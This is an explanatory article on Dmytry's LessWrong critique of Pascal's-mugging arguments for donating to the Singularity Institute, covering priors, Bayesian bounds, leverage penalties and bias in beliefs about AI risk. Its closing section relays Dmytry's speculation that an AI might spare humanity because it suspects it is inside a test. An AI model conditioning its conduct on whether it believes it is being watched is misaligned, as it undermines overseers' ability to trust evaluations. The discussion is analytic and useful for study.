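# Dmytry's Argument Against Pascal's-Mugging Reasoning for Donations to the Singularity Institute

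## Pascal's mugging, the Singularity Institute's appeals, and Dmytry's posts

In 2011 and 2012, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion forum writing as Dmytry argued that multiplying a tiny or unfounded probability by enormous stakes is not enough to justify a donation. Dmytry was referring to the Singularity Institute, a small American charity working on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Forum members called it SIAI or SI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dmytry made the argument in short posts and long comment threads. Following much of it requires familiarity with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle LessWrong readers already knew.

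### Expected value and the mugger

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a donor can pay for a treatment that will certainly save one life, or give the same money to a research project with a 1 percent chance of saving 500 lives and a 99 percent chance of saving nobody. The treatment has an expected value of 1 life. The project has an expected value of 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 0 = 5 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value alone picks the project, even though it will most likely save nobody. The rule sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 5 billion lives also has an expected value of 5 lives.

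Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute and later started LessWrong, challenged this rule with an extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if the victim refuses, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. Yudkowsky's mugger uses four arrows. Dmytry used the smaller 3^^^3, which serves the same purpose in the argument.

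Yudkowsky accepted that the stranger's threat is extremely improbable, but asked whether it is improbable enough to offset the size of the threatened harm. He started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for setting priors, which are the probabilities of claims before a particular piece of evidence arrives. Under this method, a hypothesis whose shortest description as a computer program takes K bits has a prior of roughly 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the prior.

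Some invented figures show how much faster the stake grows than the prior shrinks. If the mugger's story, with a modest number of victims, takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 1 in 10^301. Raising the number of victims to 3^^^3 lengthens the program only slightly, because the recipe for the tower is short. Even if it adds a generous 100 bits, the prior drops only to about 1 in 10^331, while the stake becomes too large for anyone to write out. A tower of just four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a hypothesis would need a description about 12 trillion bits long before its prior could cancel a stake of that size. The tower for 3^^^3 has trillions more levels. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that probability by the mugger's number still gives roughly the mugger's number.

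The problem arises because Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores the time and memory needed to run it. A universe with 3^^^3 victims therefore needs a program hardly longer than a universe with ten. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for the computation they require, but he thought this was a hack. Under the same rule, one should suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation.

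### How the mugging differs from the wager

The name "Pascal's mugging" plays on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky found the wager easy to answer, because for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another with different demands, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. Since all the expected values are supposedly infinite, and infinities of this sort are the same size, one can argue that they cancel.

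Finite stakes do not cancel in this way. If paying is even slightly more likely to save 3^^^3 people than to kill them, that small difference multiplied by the stakes is large enough to decide the matter. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. A third objected that human habits of honesty are weak evidence about someone who claims not to be an ordinary human. This objection weakens the link between the threat and the act, but with stakes this large, even a very weak link is enough to favor paying.

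In the arguments about the Singularity Institute, people also used "Pascal's wager" loosely, for any appeal to huge stakes on poor evidence. The computer scientist Nick Szabo preferred "Pascal's scams", in an essay that a LessWrong user excerpted in *Nick Szabo on acting on extremely long odds with claimed high payoffs*. Szabo agreed that a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion is worth almost $1 million of effort to someone indifferent to risk and delay. But he argued that a lottery has well-defined odds, whereas the low probability in a scam nearly always reflects poor evidence. The expected value comes out the same whether someone has computed the 1 in 1,000 or used it as a stand-in for ignorance.

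Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger the five dollars. He worried about an AI that computed expected values exactly as its programmers had specified. It would not dismiss the mugger as a person would, and even the smallest imbalance among minuscule probabilities could override everything else in its calculations. He had discussed a variant with three colleagues in the summer of 2006 but had no satisfactory solution, and he put the problem to any philosophers reading.

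Some readers lost sight of this, and others had to correct them. A commenter on Dmytry's post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* pointed out that Yudkowsky had not told the story to make people submit to muggers. Another, on Dmytry's *On accepting an argument if you have limited computational power*, called it "a popular misperception" that LessWrong doctrine was to pay. Dmytry and the forum's regulars therefore largely agreed that people should refuse the mugger, but they disagreed about what justifies the refusal and whether a request for money to reduce AI risk resembles the mugger's demand.

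### What the institute asked of donors

Around 2010 the Singularity Institute had up to four resident researchers, hosted visiting fellows for two or three months at a time, and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a critic of the institute, summarised its case for its own importance in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on 11 May 2012. According to his summary, there is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will create a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably act to maximise a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, and humans will be unable to stop it. If that function conflicts with what people want, the machine will in effect wipe humanity out. The institute called an AI "Friendly" if its utility function fit human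 wishes reasonably well.

The fundraising appeals made this case to donors in terms of expected value. In one campaign, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the software executive Edwin Evans matched every gift made up to 20 January 2011, to a total of $125,000. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Anissimov addressed readers who cared about "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent". He wrote that machines that design still better machines might transform the world as greatly as human intelligence had, for better or worse, and that working towards a good result offered "an extraordinary chance to make a difference". Tallinn went further, saying that machines would replace humans as the dominant intelligence this century, that there was only one shot at getting the transition right, and that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be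 overestimated".

The Singularity Institute ran a second campaign in the summer. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) announced that a group of donors would match gifts dollar for dollar until 31 August 2011, again up to $125,000. A full match would bring in $250,000 for the research programme and the next Summit. The staff listed what they had done since the start of 2010, including seven research papers, and what they planned, including a public list of open problems in Friendly AI. They told readers that this was a chance to "double your impact" and quoted the investor Peter Thiel, a donor, who said his key question was where a small amount could make a big difference and called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

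Both appeals describe the stakes vividly, but neither includes an estimate of how likely a disaster is or how much $1,000 would reduce that likelihood. Matching doubles the money the institute receives but doesn't show what that money achieves. A donor who wanted to repeat the calculation about the 500 lives could have taken the stakes from the appeals but would have had to supply the probability. A fundraising notice is perhaps the wrong place for such an estimate, and the institute's plans for the coming year did include documents arguing that reducing existential risk was optimal philanthropy. Neither appeal asked anyone to act on a minuscule chance. Tallinn wrote as if the transition were certain, and the institute's supporters disputed whether its case relied on tiny probabilities at all.

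Donors filled in the missing numbers themselves. In the thread under the winter appeal, where people reported gifts from £10 to $13,200, one contributor had given $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, while keeping other savings. This set off an argument about whether someone without such reserves should do the same. One commenter calculated the expected utility for an imaginary John with a 3 percent chance of losing his job. If John gives everything, he has a 97 percent chance of a result worth 27 units of utility and a 3 percent chance of hardship worth −300, for an expected value of 17.19. The commenter put the expected value of keeping the money at 0.97 and concluded that John should give. The multiplication was correct, but the recommendation depended entirely on values the commenter had made up. Another participant replied that he too could choose numbers to make either option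 look better.

### The posts and the accounts

Dmytry wrote on LessWrong about many subjects, global warming and evolutionary psychology among them. These posts bear on the argument about donations:

- *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* contains a bound on how far a mugger's request can raise the probability of the mugger's claim.
- *On accepting an argument if you have limited computational power* proposes that finding no error in an argument is insufficient grounds for accepting it; the reader should also expect to have found an error if there was one.
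- A post of 8 March 2012 concerns probabilistic risk assessment and the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts.
- "A belief propagation graph", which was online by 11 May 2012, is a diagram of the routes by which a person might come to believe in AI risk. Dmytry thought the routes through bias and science fiction short, and the route through a valid estimate so long that travelling it would take nearly as much work as building the AI.

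The rest of the case, a judgement that the institute was very unlikely to affect the risk even if the risk was real, comes mostly from comment threads, where it is less clear who was writing. In the discussion of "A belief propagation graph", a commenter disclosed being Dmytry and said they had changed the original account's password and e-mail address to gibberish after deciding LessWrong was not worth talking to. Other users identified a later account, private_messaging, as Dmytry's. One of them noted, in the thread under *a cynical explanation for why rationalists worry*, that the account's owner had admitted it.

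A third account, JaneQ, is linked to Dmytry by inference. Users in that same thread counted it among his "currently known sockpuppets", meaning extra accounts that their owner passes off as other people. Part of the evidence was stylistic, as one user had thought to compare the accounts' rare words. The accusation also came up in the discussion of Szabo's essay, where two accounts were arguing with gwern, a prominent member of the forum. One user believed that Dmytry was behind both accounts and that making them support each other was sockpuppetry. Another agreed that both were Dmytry's but rejected the term. Another comment attributed the behaviour to an attempt to get round karma, the forum's system of scoring users by votes.

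The authorship of the two posts on the mugging and on accepting arguments is secure. Some of the harshest remarks about the institute are attributed to Dmytry through other users' detective work, though this doesn't affect their merit as arguments. The name outlasted the original account. A commenter in a later thread, *tactics against antipascal mugging*, mentioned Dmytry by name and put the position bluntly, saying that talk of AI risk counts as Pascal's mugging and talk of asteroids does not, because asteroids have already caused one mass extinction, that of the dinosaurs, and AI has caused none.

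## How much a mugger's claim should change your mind

In *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, Dmytry separates the probability that the victim should have assigned to the payoff before anyone spoke from how far the mugger's words can raise it.

Write f(N) for the prior probability that giving $1,000 to a stranger saves exactly N beings. The stranger then asks for $1,000 to save N beings, an event abbreviated here as "asked". Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

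P(saves N | asked) = f(N) × P(asked | saves N) / P(asked)

The update factor is P(asked | saves N) / P(asked). Since the numerator can't exceed 1, the factor is at most 1/P(asked), so a request is weaker evidence when such requests are common. Dmytry thought this limit could be below 100 for someone who attends philosophical events and meets a philosopher playing the mugger. If only one person in the world had ever come up with the trick, the limit would be a few billion at most.

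Dmytry then assumed that f never rises as N grows. The values of f must also sum to at most 1, since they are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Each value from f(1) to f(N) is at least f(N), so N × f(N), the expected number of beings saved through this one outcome, is at most 1. This product also tends to 0 as N grows. About N/2 of those values lie between f(N/2) and f(N), so their sum is at least about half of N × f(N), and that sum tends to 0. Dmytry described this as f falling off "faster than 1/N" and concluded that f(3^^^3) is far smaller than 1/3^^^3.

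That conclusion does not quite follow, because the limit does not determine the value of N × f(N) at any particular N. For example, a prior spread evenly over every number up to 3^^^3 never increases and sums to 1, yet N × f(N) is 1 at N = 3^^^3. An update factor of 100 would then make the $1,000 worth 100 beings. Nobody would choose such a prior, but ruling it out requires a further judgment about the shape of f.

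Suppose the prior probability that the $1,000 saves exactly N beings is f(N) = 0.6/N², which sums to about 0.99. This is far too generous to strangers, since it gives a 60 percent chance of saving exactly one being. If the mugger claims 10^15 beings, the prior for that number is 6 × 10^-31, and multiplying by 10^15 gives 6 × 10^-16 expected beings. An update factor of 100 raises this to 6 × 10^-14. Even a factor of 3 billion would leave about two millionths of a being, and a larger claim would leave even less.

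Dmytry added the corollary that if f is so large that the mugger deserves the money, a stranger who has asked for nothing probably deserves it too. With an update factor of 100, an offer worth V dollars after the request was worth V/100 before it. The request changes the decision only if V lies between $1,000 and $100,000, which would be a coincidence with stakes like 3^^^3. Yet people do not run up to strangers and beg them to take money and spare 3^^^3 beings. In a reply defending the post, a commenter, presumably Dmytry, took this as a sign that people assign the claim a tiny probability until somebody makes it, then raise that probability far too much, "as a sort of reflex".

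A commenter answered that people might not have thought of it. A better objection in the same exchange is that a silent stranger is about as likely to kill the victims if you pay as if you don't, so the two possibilities nearly cancel until a request makes the killing more likely if you don't pay. You can then consistently pay the mugger and ignore the silent stranger, and the corollary fails. The bound still holds, because it limits the probability that paying saves N beings, however likely the opposite outcome is. The commenter also admitted that the cancellation would never be exact, and with a large enough f the remaining difference would still dominate every choice.

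### Round numbers

The assumption that f never rises drew the most argument. "Lots of reasonable-seeming things are false", one commenter wrote, and asked why this one was true. The defender replied that a prior can be anything that sums to 1, including one that puts all its weight on 3^^^3, so that anyone who holds it always pays the mugger. But if f rises anywhere, a mugger can at some point become more believable by adding one more victim.

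The commenters who disagreed had in mind the complexity priors that gave rise to the mugging. Under these priors, the probability of a number depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most numbers near 10^15 need about 50 bits, but 10^15 itself needs far fewer because it can be described as "1 followed by 15 zeros". If 20 bits suffice, its prior is about one in a million, and N × f(N) is nearly a billion instead of below 1. For 3^^^^3, Yudkowsky's original stake, the discrepancy is too large to write out. Dmytry noticed this problem but set it aside in a parenthetical, arguing that a complexity prior makes little sense here because it would not decrease steadily. This argument is circular because it assumes that the prior should decrease steadily, which was the point in dispute.

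A better answer in the thread is that a number as round as 3^^^^3 counts against the mugger's claim. Suppose our universe is close to the simplest one possible. The shortest way to specify how many beings suffer in it is probably to simulate the universe and count them. There is no reason for the count also to equal a number that round, and laws of physics that made it do so would be bizarre. A number that someone invented or reached by faulty reasoning is much more likely to be round.

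This works for numbers that nobody chose. A commenter replied with a story in which somebody chooses the number. In it, the laws of physics allow hypercomputers, machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. A species evolves, and one of its members builds a hypercomputer and simulates a world on it. That member then contacts someone inside the simulation and threatens to create and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number that is "easy to make up". Every step is improbable, but their combined probability is still far larger than 1/3^^^^3. The number is round because somebody picked it, and a liar would have picked a round number too.

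The defender complained about "informal use of complexities". A short program can run every possible program, and so produce every universe and every being in it. If we ignore the bits needed to single out particular beings, nothing is complex. The complaint is fair, and it suggests counting those bits. Singling out one arbitrary individual among N takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the prior by 1/N. But individuals in conspicuous positions may need fewer bits, and a person whom a Matrix operator has just contacted is in such a position.

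In another exchange, a commenter asked whether a big business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The defender asked which figure the business is more likely to be *worth*, and explained that the round price is more probable because people round nearby values to it. This explains why people often state round numbers, but it doesn't imply that actual quantities are often round.

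Rounding also undermines the worked example. If "a quadrillion" covers everything from 950 trillion to 1,050 trillion, the prior for the claim rises from 6 × 10^-31 to roughly 6 × 10^-17, the sum of f over about 10^14 numbers. Multiplying by 10^15 beings and an update factor of 100 gives 6 expected beings for $1,000, compared with 6 × 10^-14 under the exact reading. Increasing the claim no longer weakens it either, because the range of numbers that round to N widens in proportion to N, which keeps the expected value at 6. A steeper prior restores the original result. With f(N) = 0.83/N³, which also sums to about 1, the rounded claim is worth about 8 × 10^-15 beings.

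### An arbitrary number

The cap of 100 assumes that people often hear the mugger's request. This is plausible at a philosophy event if the request uses 3^^^3, the stock figure. A mugger could instead claim 963,481,207,355,914 beings. If 1 person in 100 meets a mugger, and muggers choose 15-digit numbers roughly at random, the probability of hearing this exact request is about 10^-17, which raises the cap on the update factor to 10^17. With the prior 0.6/N², the claim can then be worth about 60 beings, a very good return on $1,000.

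The calculation reaches 60 only if P(asked | saves N) is close to 1, meaning that someone able to save exactly N beings would almost certainly name that number. A lower probability reduces the result in proportion. But it would not be strange for a truthful person to give the true number. A commenter in the thread said that the prior for a random number is "crazy low", but so is the chance that a liar would happen to say it, "so the probability goes way up".

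The defender conceded a version of this. Suppose some simple way of simulating people produces an exact number of them, and a false claimant would not know that number. Anyone who gave it should be believed, and the victim would have to meet any demand, with the "number acting as password". The defender answered that Pascal's mugging contains no such password. This is true of the original story, where the victim cannot check the number, but the large update factor for the 15-digit claim does not depend on checking. The extra digits make the prior smaller and the request more surprising. These effects nearly cancel, leaving the probability that the stranger can save *some* number of beings of that size. An exact claim therefore comes out much like a rounded one. The figure of 6 × 10^-14 combined the tiny prior of an exact number with the small update factor of a familiar request. Combining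 them is valid only if a person who could save some nearby number would not have made the same request. With the cubic prior, the arbitrary number is worth at most about 8 × 10^-14 beings.

So the bound is algebraically correct, but it reliably protects the victim only when f falls considerably faster than Dmytry's two conditions require.

### Adding up every possibility

The bound applies to one outcome at a time, but an expected value sums over all the outcomes of an action. With f(N) = 0.6/N², the product N × f(N) is 0.6/N, and the sum of 0.6/N over all N grows without limit. The sum is about 21 beings up to N = 10^15, and each further factor of ten in N adds another 1.4. The expected value of giving $1,000 to a stranger who has said nothing is therefore infinite, which means that f is too large by Dmytry's corollary.

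Scaling f down does not help, since a billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. Instead, f has to fall faster as N grows. With 0.83/N³, the total is about 1.4 beings. Dmytry briefly considered a mugger who claims "more than 3^^^3" beings, and thought that any reasonable f would handle that sum too. The cubic prior does, but 0.6/N² satisfies every condition stated in the post and still gives that claim infinite expected value.

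A commenter under the post said a bigger problem than the mugging is that the sum over possible outcomes diverges. The outcomes include gains and losses of 3^^^3, gains and losses of 3^^^^3, and so on, and adding the terms in a different order can make the total rise or fall without limit. In *tactics against antipascal mugging*, a commenter pointed out that paying the mugger is an answer, though an unpopular one, whereas a divergent sum gives no answer. The problem also arises in ordinary shopping, because nobody can prove that the grocer is not a Matrix lord. Another participant, whom others in that thread took to be Dmytry, thought low probabilities were "a red herring". Adding invisible consequences to the laws of physics takes only ten or twenty extra bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of between a thousand and a million, and the consequences can be as large as one likes.

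According to the same discussion, the mugger makes money because nobody can sum over all possible scenarios, so people sum over the ones that come to mind. The mugger adds a scenario with an enormous number in it, which shifts the partial sum in favor of paying. One commenter would not accept a formalism with divergent sums as a guide to action, and suggested either using the speed prior, which also penalizes programs for running time, or admitting that nobody has a working formalism yet.

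### Leverage penalties and bounded utility

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and adopted an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's idea was that very few people can ever be solely responsible for the fate of N others, so the prior probability of being in that position should be about 1/N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. With this penalty, raising the stakes doesn't help a mugger, because the number of people at stake times the prior probability, N × 1/N, is always 1.

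The essay also contains the main objection to any such penalty. Suppose a mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, 10^(10^100), and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. A century of sensory experience could not favor a hypothesis by more than about 10^(10^26) to 1, so the victim must still believe the promise is false. The victim must also reject a colleague's simple and well-confirmed equations for dark energy if they imply that our descendants could number a googolplex. Yudkowsky found a partial way out. If the sky is a billion times more likely to tear when the mugger is honest, the probability of saving 3^^^3 lives rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion times that. The offer is then worth a billion lives in expectation, so the victim pays despite being almost certain that the mugger is lying.

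Dmytry's steeper prior does not allow even this. With 0.6/N² on exact numbers, evidence of a billion to one raises the quadrillion-being claim to only 6 × 10^-7 expected beings, and at 3^^^3 it has no measurable effect. The prior that best resists unsupported claims also does worst when the mugger has real evidence. Yudkowsky himself would respond to the torn sky by concluding that the prior had been wrong and starting to listen. He granted that this is not coherent Bayesian reasoning, and insisted that the mugger has to show the evidence, not just ask someone to imagine it.

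A 1/N penalty alone also leaves the total infinite, because every N contributes one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with a complexity penalty. A scenario that takes K bits to describe then has a prior of roughly 2^-K/N and contributes roughly 2^-K expected lives, and these contributions have a finite sum. He still described the problem as "wide-open".

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern's website, raises a difficulty for any prior that falls faster than 1/N. A mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising a small reward each time, may succeed where one who asks for $20 and promises the combined reward fails. The victim's decision then depends on how the mugger divides the deal. The victim might avoid this by treating the 2,000 promises as a single claim, but would have to notice that they belong together. The essay favors the 1/N prior because the victim then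 gives the same answer however the deal is divided. It notes that this prior also has an odd consequence. Under it, humanity should start out thinking its chance of affecting global warming is one in hundreds of billions or less, because the outcome would affect so many future people.

Bounded utility limits the values of outcomes without changing their probabilities. If no outcome can be worth more than some maximum B, a claim with probability p adds at most p × B, and total expected utility can never exceed B. Two papers by Peter de Blanc, cited in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, show that an unbounded computable utility function has no well-defined expected value under a Solomonoff-style prior. But B is hard to choose. If it is very high, a mugger with modest credibility still gets paid, and if it is low, an agent that has nearly reached it stops caring whether it saves a thousand more people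 or two thousand. Some commenters accepted a limit on how much good could happen to themselves but saw no reason to limit how bad a moral catastrophe could be.

Other replies concern what else the money could do. A commenter on Dmytry's post argued that if producing vast numbers of happy minds is possible at all, there are probably better ways to spend money on it than giving cash to muggers. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a "many muggers" response within classical decision theory, modeled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that rival possibilities cancel exactly, so these replies must show that the alternatives are at least as good as paying.

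Dmytry's approach still has defenders. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing. It concedes that a prior that penalizes large effects can still favor some long-shot gambles.

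## When an argument with no visible flaw should still be refused

The Bayesian bound applies once a victim has a prior for the mugger's claim. Dmytry's *On accepting an argument if you have limited computational power* addresses an earlier step, deciding whether to accept an argument at all. Dmytry pointed out that people who accept any argument in which they can find no fallacy are open to Pascal's mugging "and other exploits", even though doing so seems rational. Under the post's stricter rule, readers accept an argument only if they also expect that they would have found an error if there was one.

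Dmytry's model for argument was the mathematical proof. In a fully formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker has to apply the rules reliably but doesn't have to understand the theorem, so a machine with no intelligence can check it. The checker finds a bad step on reaching that line. In ordinary prose, the error may be a word that changes its meaning halfway through or a possibility nobody listed, and a careful reader can miss either. Dmytry therefore wanted persuaders to make flaws in their arguments easy to find, and complained that people often seem to design thought experiments to make flaws hard to find.

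### What "I found no error" is worth

Suppose a reader thinks that 10 percent of arguments of a certain kind are sound, and that sound arguments always pass inspection. Of 1,000 such arguments, 100 are sound and 900 are not. If a bad argument passes 90 percent of the time, 810 bad ones get through along with the 100 good ones. An argument that has passed is then sound with probability 100/910, or 11 percent, barely above the original 10 percent. If a bad argument passes only 1 percent of the time, 9 get through, and the probability rises to 100/109, or 92 percent.

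In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the limiting case, in which bad arguments pass scrutiny as often as good ones. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that feeling convinced was no evidence in this field, and that he should keep his prior. He added that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

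Neither Dmytry's rule nor Alexander's reduces the probability to zero, and when the stake is 3^^^3, even a small probability is enough for the mugger's argument to work. One commenter on Dmytry's post worried that doubts of this sort could excuse anything. A donor could ask how anyone knows that passing over one child with a rare cancer will save more people in Africa. The commenter wrote that measurements help, but "you still have to decide to do something ever".

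Doubt about an argument can also raise a probability. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed this for the risks of particle physics experiments in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A risk assessment gives the probability of disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose a safety report puts that probability at 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. The 1 in 1,000 figure may be too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that about one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results.

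Dmytry's caution is also a problem for anyone who refuses the mugger by calculation. A victim who puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 10^-30 relies on some argument for that figure, perhaps about the shape of the prior, and nobody's arguments about priors are reliable to one part in 10^30. Someone who applies the caution evenly will distrust both the case for paying and any very small probability offered as the reason not to pay.

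### Rare emergencies and common mistakes

Dmytry's example of model error was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a heavy bystander onto the track. In a related case, a surgeon cuts up a traveller for organs. Dmytry argued that these stories simplify the world no more than most models do, but that here the simplification reverses the answer. Situations in which killing one person would save ten are very rare, and people mistakenly believe they are in one much more often, so most of the people killed to save others would die in vain.

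The post gives no figures, so the following are illustrative. Suppose that killing one person would really save ten in one decision in a million, and that people wrongly believe they face such a case in one decision in 10,000. Over a million decisions, those who act on the belief kill 101 people and save 10. The policy does net harm once there are more than nine mistakes for each genuine case. That threshold rises with the stakes, however. When a stranger offers to save 3^^^3 people, false offers would have to outnumber true ones by about 3^^^3 to 1 before error rates alone justified refusing, and nobody could observe such a rate.

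Several commenters objected that the whole purpose of a thought experiment is to consider extreme cases. One compared this to sketching y = x/(x² + 1), where it helps to know what happens as x goes to infinity even if the sketch only runs from −2 to 2. A defender of the post replied that nobody faults special relativity for failing in stories about objects that move faster than light. The opponent answered that relativity excludes such objects, whereas a moral theory can't exclude situations just because they are unlikely or confusing. Physicists would have missed a great deal if they had been content with Newton's laws because they worked in all practical cases.

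The defender's last answer was that in practice "A" is shorthand for "I think A is true", so an adequate moral theory has to allow for false beliefs. That is right about how people should act, but it doesn't answer the opponent's question, which was which act would be better if the facts were certain. Another commenter had already combined the two positions. He accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, as the core of ethics, but would not kill one person to save ten, much as engineers don't use quantum mechanics to design aircraft.

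Dmytry also asked anyone arguing from an imperfect model to estimate how much its errors affect the conclusion, but admitted not knowing how to build models that make this easy. A commenter suggested running the model many times with inputs varied within their error ranges and looking at the spread of results, as researchers do when simulating the atmosphere, but nobody knows those ranges for the mugger's story.

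### The simulated amoeba

The longest exchange under the post began when one commenter proposed asking the mugger for a small demonstration, such as a program that simulates an amoeba, and walking away if the mugger refused. The test is sensible by Dmytry's standard because a fraud should fail it, provided that the victim can tell a real simulation from an animation. One participant drafted some twenty questions for this test, including how many simulated amoebas it would take to put out a forest fire. A fake programmed always to answer "yes" would get several of them wrong.

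The main reply, from one commenter, was that a refusal to perform lowers the probability of the claim only by a constant factor. If one genuine superbeing in 10,000 would refuse, the refusal divides the odds that the mugger is genuine by 10,000, and the mugger can make up for this by adding an arrow to the number of victims. The same commenter later suggested that a genuine being might have only a narrow channel into our universe. Someone else thought that confidence should fall in proportion to the gap between what the mugger claims and what the mugger will demonstrate. The answer was that greater power doesn't imply greater willingness to perform, since hardly any leading mathematician would reply to a letter asking for 2 × 3 + 4, while schoolchildren might.

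The proposer fell back on a smaller threat, a quadrillion deaths, and still wanted the amoeba. But the ordinary calculation works at that size. If the threat has a probability of 10^-20, the expected loss is 10^15 × 10^-20, or one hundred-thousandth of a death. When pressed, the proposer claimed to assign a probability of zero when there is no evidence. Another participant objected that a probability of zero can never rise, whatever evidence the mugger then provides. Some claims also can't be tested safely. Testing whether a particle collider will destroy the Earth, for example, would mean running it.

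One comment in the thread illustrates Dmytry's rule better than the post does. The commenter, who claimed to be fairly intelligent, took four days to notice that there may not be enough possible people for the mugger's threat. A being made of 10^30 parts, each with 10^30 possible states, can exist in (10^30)^(10^30) ways, and a power tower of five threes is larger than that. The objection may not be decisive, because the mugger could threaten duplicates, but even if it is, a victim in an alley wouldn't have four days to find it.

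The proposer was content with a rule for daily life, but "yawn and move on" is not yet an algorithm for the kind of AI Yudkowsky worried about.

### How a belief about AI arrives

In "A belief propagation graph", posted on 10 May 2012, Dmytry applied similar reasoning to the risk of an AI catastrophe. The post's diagram gives each route to belief a latency, the time a signal takes to travel along it. Innate fears, religion, xenophobia, fiction and other biases act almost at once. Rules of thumb for sorting beliefs take slightly longer, and imagining the AI as a kind of person takes longer still. The route through a valid estimate is the slowest because it passes through so many unknowns. Dmytry argued that until someone completes it, anyone who holds a view got it by a shorter route. Discarding the biases one notices doesn't help, because what remains of them is still stronger than a signal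 that hasn't arrived.

Dmytry also argued that science fiction writers chose the hypothesis of an AI that rapidly improves itself and destroys humanity from a huge number of possible plots because it was exciting. There must then be many comparable stories, which share a total probability of less than 1. If 1,000 of them are mutually exclusive and nothing favors any of them, each has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

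This reasoning works only when the story has nothing in its favor except that someone told it, and when it is one narrow plot among others. "A machine with goals unlike ours displaces us" covers many plots. The idea also comes only partly from fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge credited another novelist, Greg Bear, with the picture of vast changes within hours. But Vinge also traced the idea to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stan Ulam paraphrased a conversation with John von Neumann.

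Some readers liked the idea of latency but didn't understand the model. One had "no idea" how it worked and asked Dmytry to explain it rigorously, with a simpler example. The tentative reply was "Math homework takes time", meaning that an estimate doesn't begin to improve until some minimum amount of work is done. This is plausible for hard problems, but it gives no way to measure the latencies, and the conclusion depends on how they compare.

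Another commenter went through Dmytry's list of biases and denied most of them, but acknowledged a strong influence from Vinge's novels. When asked whether the worry would exist without LessWrong and the institute, the commenter produced a 1997 post warning that the Singularity might turn out badly for many people. This rules out the community as the source of the commenter's concern, but not fiction. Dmytry's side answered that even small biases matter if the valid signal is smaller. If so, they matter equally for people who feel sure that the risk is low, as Dmytry partly allowed in noting that fiction can push either way. The graph supports uncertainty about AI risk, but a low estimate would need its own argument.

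### Dmytry's own long shot

The same post gives a reason to expect an AI to spare humanity. An AI that knows intelligent designers made it can't be certain that its world is real. It may be inside a test, and testing for friendliness makes more sense than testing for unfriendliness. Sparing humans would reduce its early growth by only a microscopic amount, so even an AI whose only goal is paperclips should leave them alone. Dmytry insisted that this is not a Pascal's wager, because the reward for passing need not exceed the value of what the AI already has.

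Dmytry set the value of survival at 1. On that scale, if the chance of being in a test is one in a million and sparing humanity would use one-billionth of the AI's resources, the AI should spare them, since the expected gain of 0.000001 is a thousand times the sacrifice. This calculation has no towers of exponents, but multiplying every value by a billion leaves the decision unchanged and turns it into giving up 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion. What matters is the ratio of the possible gain to the sacrifice, which is large here because the sacrifice is so small. The argument is still much less extreme than the mugging, whose ratio has no limit.

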